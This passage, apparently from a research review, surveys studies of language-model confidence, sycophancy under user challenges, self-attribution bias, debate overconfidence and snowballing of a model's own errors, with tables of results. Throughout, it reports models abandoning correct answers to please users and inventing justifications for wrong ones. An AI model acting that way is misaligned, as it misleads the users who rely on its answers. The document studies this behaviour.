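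Models were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn, by an average of 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 on the three measures. The same options appeared in both arrangements, so the difference is unwarranted. Its size varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages were only 1.5 points higher for answers in its own turn, while Qwen3 30B's verbal ratings were 0.461 higher.

The inflation also shows in the sum of a model's confidence in the four options. Only one option can be right, so the sum should be 100%. It was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's turn. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the overconfidence but left much of it.

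The effect also appeared when questions had no listed options. Average confidence rose by between 0.075 and 0.196 on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without options, although Gemma 3 27B showed almost no increase on the maths problems. GPT-5.2, which is considerably newer than GPT-4o, was also more confident in its own answers on MMLU, by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on the three measures.

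Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, which would lead a model to favour the user's answer. But the user in their prompt presents an answer without claiming to believe it, so the model has little to defer to. The wording also differs between the two arrangements. The prompt asks for a percentage for "your answer" when the answer is in the model's turn, and for "the answer" when it is in the user's message. Part of the difference in confidence may therefore come from the word "your" rather than from the turn in which the answer appears.

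An answer can have this effect even if the model didn't write it. Most of the "own" answers in this experiment were prefills, which are text inserted into the model's turn. Kim and Kang tested whether prefilled answers affect confidence differently, using five small open models. Each model first gave a guess and a probability in one reply. The researchers then prefilled the same guess and let the model write only the probability. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between the two conditions. The text before the probability was nearly the same in both, and a model has no other information about whether it wrote the guess.

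The models in that study also favoured their own wrong answers, even though the prompt named no author. A model's wrong answers are the ones it found most plausible, so it would probably rate them highly whatever their source. Only an experiment that keeps the answer fixed and changes its apparent source can distinguish this effect from a bias towards the model's own work.

### The effect of the label alone

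Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They measured quality ratings, not confidence in an answer, but the manipulation is much the same as in the attribution experiment.

Earlier studies asked models to rate pieces of writing. Their results are hard to interpret because a model may favour its own writing either because it recognises the style or because it writes better than the other models. Chae and colleagues instead had each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles for a story. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence.

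Without labels, the models seemed to prefer their own selections. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied. On each criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false.

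Selections labeled "own" received an average rating of about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for those with the other label. The true author made no measurable difference. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label, so the newest generation still responds to a claim of authorship, even a false one.

The "own" label raised scores relative to the unlabelled ratings, and the "another language model" label lowered them. The lower scores complicate the interpretation of the attribution experiment with Gemma, in which showing an answer attributed to another model had no effect on how often Gemma switched. An answer may influence the model only if it appears to be the model's own. Or any visible answer may have some influence, but Gemma gave this one less weight because it was attributed to another model. Running the experiment with an unattributed answer alongside the two labelled versions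 could distinguish these explanations.

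## What happens to an answer when the user keeps challenging it?

A model becomes more confident in an answer when it can see that it gave that answer earlier, but an objection from the user often outweighs that effect. How much the model's confidence should change depends on what the objection contains. Suppose the model has said that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. The user might ask "Are you sure?", contradict the answer without giving a reason ("You're wrong"), offer a counter-argument ("Work began in 1882, and no bridge takes eight years"), or supply new evidence, such as a scanned newspaper from 1891 that reports the opening. Only the argument and the newspaper contain a reason to update. This argument is weak, so the model should consider it and keep its answer.

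*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction in longer conversations. In one example, the user, a team lead, suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that this is unproven. The model should keep that view if the user only says "I need you to take my side", but revise it if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose. The test counts it as a failure if the model gives in without a reason or refuses to revise its view when given one.

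Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, so a changed answer isn't sycophantic in itself. Even a flat contradiction can be indirect evidence if the user objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80, and a knowledgeable user contradicts 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After a contradiction, the probability that the answer is right is

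$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.10}{0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90} \approx 0.31$$

If the user contradicts every answer, the probability stays at 0.80. Researchers usually challenge every answer, so a bare challenge in their experiments carries no information. The model can't infer this from a single conversation.

### Caving and correction in one figure

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, on maths and medical questions. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. This much-cited figure includes changes in both directions, and most were corrections. The model moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 43.52% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%.

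When a model's first answer was wrong, the rebuttal argued for the correct one, so most of the headline figure consists of models accepting a valid correction. The 14.66% is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong, so the models must have given up a larger share of their right answers. Fanous and colleagues report that simple rebuttals led to the most corrections, and rebuttals with a citation led to the most new errors.

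### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

Saadat and Nemzer (2026) count the two directions separately in *Certainty robustness*. They work for TELUS Digital, which sells AI services, and they accessed the models through its platform. Their Certainty Robustness Benchmark tests four models from 2025 on 200 maths and reasoning questions, each with one right answer. After a model answers a question, the researchers continue the conversation in three separate ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by saying "You are wrong!", and by asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100.

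| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
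| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

Claude kept nearly all its right answers after being asked "Are you sure?" but lost most of them after being contradicted. GPT-5.2 lost more after the question than after the contradiction, which is odd, since the question doesn't claim that the answer is wrong. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the models have learned conversational habits for each kind of remark and do not rely on one underlying estimate of certainty.

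The benchmark has no neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, so some changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. That variation can't explain why Claude abandoned 9 right answers after one message and 93 after the other. A second look can also help a model that rarely abandons right answers. Gemini had five more right answers after "Are you sure?" than before it.

Gemini's average confidence score of 69.0 doesn't show that its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, though Saadat and Nemzer interpret it as good calibration. A model gains its stated confidence in points when its answer is right and loses the same number when it is wrong. With Gemini's accuracy of 84.5%, a model that rated every answer 100 would also average 69.0 (84.5 − 15.5).

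Claude's average score was 39.4 and GPT-5.2's was 42.7. Given their accuracy, rating every answer 100 would have scored only 31.0 and 33.0, and any lower constant rating would have scored less. Both models must therefore have rated their right answers higher on average than their wrong ones, yet each gave up more than half of its right answers under one of the two challenges.

### Four objections in a row

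Real users may object more than once. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, sent ten models four objections to each medical answer, whether or not it was right. The objections began with mild confusion and moved on to a misconception, then a personal counterexample, and finally open scepticism about the AI. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them and also judged whether the answer had changed. One set of questions consisted of 897 case reports that needed a diagnosis. The other had 1,000 questions about research abstracts, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the possible answers. The table gives the share of first answers that a model had not yet changed:

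| Model | Diagnoses, after one objection | After four | Abstracts, after one objection | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 91.9% | 88.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 94.2% | 83.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| o4-mini | 93.4% | 83.8% | 63.9% | 14.8% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 85.3% | 59.0% | 12.1% |
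| GPT-4.1 | 84.3% | 48.8% | 55.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 53.9% | 14.3% |

Gemini models held firm here, as they did in the TELUS benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned more than half its diagnoses after the user expressed mild confusion, although "Are you sure?" had hardly affected its maths. A diagnosis is harder to recheck than a calculation, and o4-mini wrote each objection to fit the case, so even a mild one could point towards an alternative. Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and capped their replies at 300 tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o4-mini as the judge on 500 of the cases, all ten models appeared firmer, though the order of the three companies stayed the same.

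Nearly every model kept fewer of its answers about the abstracts. Kim and colleagues suggest that models had little room to qualify or defend a position when they could choose from only three words. The scoring probably contributed too, because a diagnosis counted as changed only if the new reply contradicted it, while a move from "yes" to "maybe" counted as a change.

When challenged, most of the models changed their right answers more often than their wrong ones. GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers about the abstracts and 68.4% of its wrong ones, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one. An accurate model should give up wrong answers more easily, since the arguments against them are better. Kim and colleagues conclude that models defend wrong answers with more confidence, but they did not measure confidence. Another explanation is that many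 of the wrong answers may have been "maybe", an option the researchers noticed models tended to choose and keep. "Maybe" is wrong whenever the abstract supports a definite answer.

### Arguments for a false answer

A counter-argument gives a model something to evaluate, and a false one can mislead the model even if it has no tendency to please the user. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages in favour of the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, emotion or claims of credibility. Some versions added a persuasive tactic, such as polite wording or statistics.

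A model might write "I see your point" and keep its answer, or reject the argument and shift anyway. So after each message, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for only "Yes" or "No" and read the probabilities of the first token. They left this exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns.

Their robustness score is 100% minus the share of questions on which a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one within four messages. Without added tactics, GPT-4o mini averaged 71.7% across the three subjects. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.3% and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 32.5%, so a larger model wasn't necessarily more robust. Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.5%, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message.

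Asking a model to state its confidence with each answer usually made it abandon correct answers faster. The researchers had expected this to steady the model, because people who keep expressing an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worse under every condition. The effect reversed in some small models. Mistral 7B's score on general facts rose from 8.9% to 45.2% when it had to state its confidence.

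Stated confidence usually declined over several turns before an answer changed, and answers that started with lower confidence changed sooner. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a confidence rating may expose doubt that would otherwise have gone unstated, or that producing the rating may interfere with the main task. They didn't test either explanation. The models are old and mostly small, so the result may not apply to current commercial systems.

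A system prompt that told the models to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments helped considerably. On the questions the researchers set aside for testing remedies, it raised GPT-4o mini's robustness from 60.1% to 95.0%, and fine-tuning raised it to 98.6%. However, every argument in the study favoured a false answer, so a model that ignored all objections would score 100% but would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake.

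### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, which commonly follows instruction fine-tuning. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the chat model learns to agree.

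Some evidence supports the first step. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that human annotators, and models trained on their choices, often preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful correction. This shows that preference training can reward sycophancy, but a model could already be sycophantic before that training begins.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for this by testing three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In one test, the researchers challenged the models' answers to maths and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. These are the rates at which right answers became wrong:

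| Model | Base model | After instruction fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models, which had not yet been trained to please users, abandoned their answers most often when challenged. In the text they imitate, an objection may often come before an admission of error. Preference training then reduced how often two of the three models did this. The base models also produced many malformed replies, which the researchers filtered out, so the first column is less reliable than the others.

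Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with users' opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of test and model, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the increase in agreement with opinions came before preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase came after it, in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

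The usual account is partly right. Yang and colleagues found that, in all three model families, the preferred replies in the training data activated a "sycophancy" direction inside the models more strongly than the rejected replies did. Human preferences may also have entered through instruction fine-tuning, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the data for it. The companies behind the largest commercial models don't publish the intermediate copies needed for a similar test.

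### Debates that make both sides surer

Models become more confident during formal debates with other models, even though sycophancy would make them less confident when someone argues against them. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models from 2024 and early 2025 argue for or against policy motions in three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

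In debates between different models, the average bet on winning rose from 72.9 before the models had read any opposing argument to 83.3 at the end. A stronger model could be right to expect a win, so the more useful test has a model debate an identical copy and tells it that the opponent is equally capable. Average confidence in that test rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances average 50% at every stage, and the whole rise is unwarranted. In 35% of these debates, both copies ended with bets above 75.

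In another version, the prompt also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The average opening bet was 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1% by the end. Opening bets ranged across models from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini, so some models didn't repeat the figure in the prompt.

When a model placed each bet, it had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so it had read one more speech from its own side. This could inflate its confidence throughout the debate, but it doesn't readily explain why its confidence rose. The model's own speeches made up all the speeches it had read at the first bet, two-thirds at the second and three-fifths at the third, so the imbalance shrank as its confidence grew.

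### An assigned role

The roles that models play could explain both results. In a chat, the model writes as an assistant to a dissatisfied user, so an apology and a new answer are a natural continuation. In a debate, the prompt assigns the model a side, and Prasad and Nguyen's instructions also required it to quote an opposing claim and rebut it. Conceding once makes it more natural for the model to concede again, while writing a rebuttal gives it more arguments for its own side. The model could respond in either way without having judged how strong the opposing argument was.

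Some evidence suggests that roles matter in this way. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) starts from earlier findings that models often defer to a user who challenges their answer, but identify the better answer more reliably when they judge two candidates side by side. A model acting as a judge has no answer of its own to retract and no unhappy user to satisfy. Huang and colleagues changed the role more directly, with a system prompt that gave the model a persona with low self-esteem. GPT-4o mini's robustness dropped by an average of 19.2 percentage points, though Qwen 2.5 7B became slightly firmer on general facts.

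The replies in the medical study fit the same explanation. Gemini models tended to acknowledge the user's concern and then defend their diagnosis, which Kim and colleagues call "Yes, but...". Claude models more often followed "Yes, and...", agreeing with the objection and building on it. Both used phrases such as "You are absolutely right to question this", so politeness alone didn't determine whether a model kept its answer. This comparison is only qualitative, and the "Yes, and..." pattern may result from giving way rather than cause it.

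Role can't be the whole explanation, because stating the odds lowered the debaters' opening bets by 14 points while their role stayed the same. In the advice experiments with Gemma, opposing advice also moved confidence too far, although it came from a third party rather than a dissatisfied user. The debates and the chats also measured different things, since the debaters bet on winning an argument about policy, while the chats measured confidence that a factual answer was true.

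Giving the model a firmer role can also make it worse at dealing with people. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations with a persistent user and scored accuracy separately from how well the replies acknowledged the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the replies became cold and dismissive.

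## Does writing its own reasoning first make a model better informed or only surer?

Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, sometimes thousands of tokens of it. This reasoning can change a model's confidence, as a user's objections can.

Writing its reasoning first could help a model. Asked when the Forth Bridge opened, it might write that work began in 1882 and took about eight years, which is a good reason to answer 1890. It might also notice that it can't rule out 1891. But writing can also add unsupported claims. The model might invent the claim that Queen Victoria opened the bridge in 1891, then become surer of 1891 because that sentence is now in its context.

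### Why a model might learn from its own inventions

The online essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* gives a reason to expect that writing its reasoning first makes a model surer but not better informed. It starts with an imaginary document in which a Princeton physics professor calls the "Neural Pseudospectral Method" the state of the art for simulating a certain exotic plasma. A reader who knows nothing about the field can still conclude that the professor will keep treating this method as the best one, and that it probably is the best one, since an expert would know.

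Throughout training, a model reads text written by other people, which often contains facts the model hasn't learned. Using each new fact to anticipate what comes next improves the model's predictions, so training reinforces this habit.

When the model generates text, however, its own samples become part of its input. If a sample contains a "fact" that the model had no information about, the model must have made it up, but it still treats that "fact" as evidence, just as it learned to treat earlier text in training. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the text a model was trained on and the text it processes in use.

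Suppose a model gives 1890 a probability of 0.6 and 1891 a probability of 0.4. It samples one date, writes it down, and then treats it as if it came from an expert who is right 90% of the time. Its confidence in that date rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 0.93, if it wrote 1890, and to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 0.86, if it wrote 1891. Either way, it becomes much more confident in the date it wrote, although sampling that date gave it no new information about the bridge.

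According to the essay, chat training makes this worse because it teaches the model to write what an ideal expert would write. Such an expert seldom stops halfway through a document to admit a mistake, so the model will rarely retract a claim and will treat its own inventions as if they came from a reliable source.

Training the model to admit ignorance is also harder than training it to answer well. An annotator only needs to know the truth to write a good answer, but must also know what the model knows to write "I don't know" in the right places.

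The essay presents this as one cause of overconfidence among others, and it reports no experiment. A footnote makes an exception for step-by-step reasoning, which may bring up information the model has learned but doesn't always recall.

### Whether it matters who seems to have written the text

In the attribution experiment with Gemma, the model stuck to its own visible answers but not to answers attributed to another model. This suggests that it does not treat every earlier statement as outside information. If it did, an answer attributed to another model should influence it at least as much as one of its own.

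A defender of the argument could reply that readers trust some authors more than others. The professor's claim is persuasive because a professor made it. Chat training casts the model itself as the expert, while the prompt in the Gemma experiment said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. This reply is reasonable, especially since models give more weight to advice when the prompt calls the adviser an expert. But it weakens the argument, because a model's growing confidence in its own answers would then depend mostly on the expert role rather than on a general habit of learning from text.

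The defender could also point to *Pigeonholing* (2026), which tested seven open models on hard multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers earlier in the conversation influenced the models, whether the user or the assistant had given them. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer there, even a wrong one. The researchers picked the assistant's mistakes at random from the options, so the models were not simply returning to answers they already favoured. But the models could have been copying the mistakes without treating them as evidence.

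Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared the two positions directly by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own turn. In one example, the error is that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user writes it, the model corrects it. When the same words are in the model's turn, the model ends its reply there. Tsui measures the gap as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

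If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models corrected errors in the user's turn much more often than the same errors in their own, so they evidently didn't accept everything they read.

The training data are consistent with the essay's account of experts who seldom retract. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in datasets used for fine-tuning. The median example in the ordinary chat datasets contained none, while the medians in two large sets of model-written reasoning were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

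The experiment's design partly explains the size of the blind spot. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model can stop writing, whereas a user's message requires a new reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, which makes stopping less natural, cut the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Tsui also inserted the errors artificially. When Tsui gave models their own real mistakes in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound, but they suggest that most natural errors persist for reasons other than whose turn they are in.

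### Answering first and justifying afterwards

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration of a model building on its own mistake. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then in use, both of which OpenAI has long since replaced. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities.

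A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is probably too little to test a large number for primality or to trace a chain of flights. Yet GPT-4 began 95.67% of its replies to such questions with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. Both then justified the answer they had given. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is actually 9,685, and when asked in a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

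ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6%. Zhang and colleagues then showed each model the false claims from its own explanations, without the original answer. ChatGPT identified 67.37% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87.03%. The researchers call these claims snowballed hallucinations because they result from staying consistent with an earlier error rather than from a lack of knowledge.

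A model's preference for one answer can distort both sets of figures. All the questions of one type had the same right answer, so the low accuracy partly reflects a bias towards the wrong word. Random guessing would have been right half the time. The right verdict on a false claim was also always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would seem good at recognising its errors. Because the new conversation removed the first answer from the context, the results also can't show whether the model had treated that answer as evidence or had only written a continuation that fitted it.

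Asking for the reasoning first greatly reduced errors. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But a mistake within the reasoning can still snowball into further mistakes. ChatGPT once wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had two, and then invented the third. Of the answers that GPT-4 still got wrong, about 95% contained a snowballed error.

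Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long factual answers from newer open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. Larger models still made fewer unsupported claims overall. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest.

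Some of this clustering could arise because an answer moves into a part of the subject the model knows less well. Chakrabarti got the same result using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which rules out differences between whole topics as the cause, but not differences between parts of one answer.

The models also seemed surer of an unsupported claim when it directly followed another one. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is high when repeated samples differ in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower for these claims than for the first unsupported claim in a run. A tool that flags errors by looking for disagreement among samples would therefore miss more of the later errors.

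### Mistakes in the history of a reasoning model

Reasoning models are less prone to snowballing, but not immune. They reason before answering, so their first word doesn't have to commit them to an answer. On the errors in Tsui's tests, they had little or no blind spot, and some did better when the error was in their own turn. Qwen3-32B can run with or without reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% of the time with it. Adding "Wait" without switching on reasoning raised the figure from 4.5% to 79.3%, so the model could already correct most of these errors but rarely did.

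Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones over a long conversation. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They filled the model's earlier turns with a chosen share of wrong totals. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

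Without reasoning, even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse on the hundredth turn the more errors their history contained. Qwen3 with reasoning was unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the model to favor correct answers over likely continuations. Or earlier turns may have affected the model less, because the conversation kept its earlier totals but not the reasoning behind them, and its new reasoning didn't refer back to those totals. Removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

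Models find it harder to recover from mistakes in their current reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but often failed to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures, the model had at least one "aha moment", but it only rechecked a step in its current line of thought and kept solving the wrong problem. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts.

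The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models on tests that reward step-by-step computation. On LogiQA2, a logic test where recognising a pattern is often enough, the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate (58.4% against 54.1%).

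### Reasoning that brings out alternatives

Recovering from a mistake improves accuracy, but reasoning could also make a model's stated confidence more informative. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. They asked it 270 questions, mostly about facts or mathematics, and had it give each answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%.

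The researchers controlled how much the model wrote before answering. They cut its reasoning off at a set number of tokens, and if it stopped too early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. In one of the paper's examples, about where Charles Babbage was born, the model's reasoning first mentions Cambridge and, after "Wait", London as well.

For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning and used semantic entropy as the measure of uncertainty. This took about as many tokens in total as one answer with 200 tokens of reasoning. In the AUROC for the ten samples, lower entropy counts as higher confidence:

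| Questions | No reasoning: accuracy | AUROC | 200 tokens of reasoning: accuracy | AUROC | Ten samples: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51% | 0.66 | 53% | 0.84 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 27% | 0.59 | 56% | 0.73 | 25% | 0.86 |
| All 270 | 39% | 0.56 | 55% | 0.72 | 37% | 0.88 |

The results on factual questions are the best evidence that writing out its reasoning can expose a model's uncertainty. Reasoning hardly changed how many questions the model got right, but its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, the model also solved many more problems when it reasoned first, so the AUROCs with and without reasoning describe rather different sets of answers.

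Across all the questions, when the model wrote 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning first, its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. This is the opposite of what the distribution-shift argument implies. The model was still badly overconfident. It reached 63% accuracy, but those averages imply a mean confidence of roughly 89%.

Podolak and Verma found that a separate model could recover very similar confidences by reading only the reasoning, which supports their view that the reasoning contains the relevant information. But they go too far in concluding that the model has no hidden estimate of its confidence to read out and has to explore possible answers before it can report one. An AUROC of 0.66 on facts without reasoning is better than chance, and other models' token probabilities also separate right answers from wrong ones without reasoning,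 as GPT-4o's did in the abstention experiment. The model may have the information before it reasons but not reflect it in its stated confidence.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason before answering and an immediate reply was an unfamiliar format. A model also has to keep exploring to benefit from reasoning, and Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text in the prompt can suppress its checks.

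### Phrases that go with high or low confidence

A separate model might infer the original model's confidence from the wording of its reasoning as well as from the alternatives in it. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for such wording in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. They had nine open models reason through 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to the reasoning, and used log-probabilities to compute confidence in the chosen option. They then used regression to find phrases of one to five words whose frequency helped predict that confidence.

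In the version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen, "really stuck" was, predictably, associated with much lower confidence. But in both this model and the version built on Llama, phrases with "wait" or "hmm" were often associated with higher confidence. Perhaps the models used these words when checking an answer that they then confirmed. The same phrase could also have opposite associations in different models, so no list of confident phrases would work for all of them.

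A phrase may indicate only what kind of question the model was answering. "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" also predicted low confidence in the Qwen version, presumably because the model was less sure of its answers to math problems.

To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases that best predicted high confidence. In a separate run, they told it to use them. If the phrases cause overconfidence, calibration error (ECE) should fall in the first case and rise in the second:

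| Model | ECE, normal | ECE, phrases avoided | ECE, phrases used | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, phrases avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama) | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 | 62.0% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% |
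| gpt-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% |

Telling the models to avoid the phrases reduced calibration error in seven of the nine, which Ozaki and colleagues take as evidence of a causal link. But telling them to use the phrases also reduced it in five, and for Qwen3 and Phi-4 mini the two opposite instructions had almost the same effect. Calibration improved greatly in the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Either instruction probably changed much more of the reasoning than the phrases it mentioned. A better test would be to insert or delete a phrase in otherwise identical reasoning and then measure confidence.

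### Elaborating without an objection

A model can also build on its own earlier replies when a user keeps asking for more detail. If it treats those replies as evidence, its confidence should gradually rise. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted this rise before collecting data from three commercial models. After each model's first answer, Harshavardhan sent four follow-ups that requested more detail, such as a step-by-step explanation of its reasoning, without agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. As a control, Harshavardhan also asked the same question five times in separate conversations.

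The predicted general rise didn't appear. Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.032, compared with 0.004 across the separate conversations. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.001, but neither change was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence either way. The study has a single author and used only 15 questions per model for the follow-ups, split evenly among factual, technical and open-ended questions. Nearly all of Claude's fall came from the five open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped by 0.094. The result had a p-value of 0.029, which isn't strong given that three models were tested. On factual questions, all three models started at or near full confidence, so their confidence could hardly rise as predicted.

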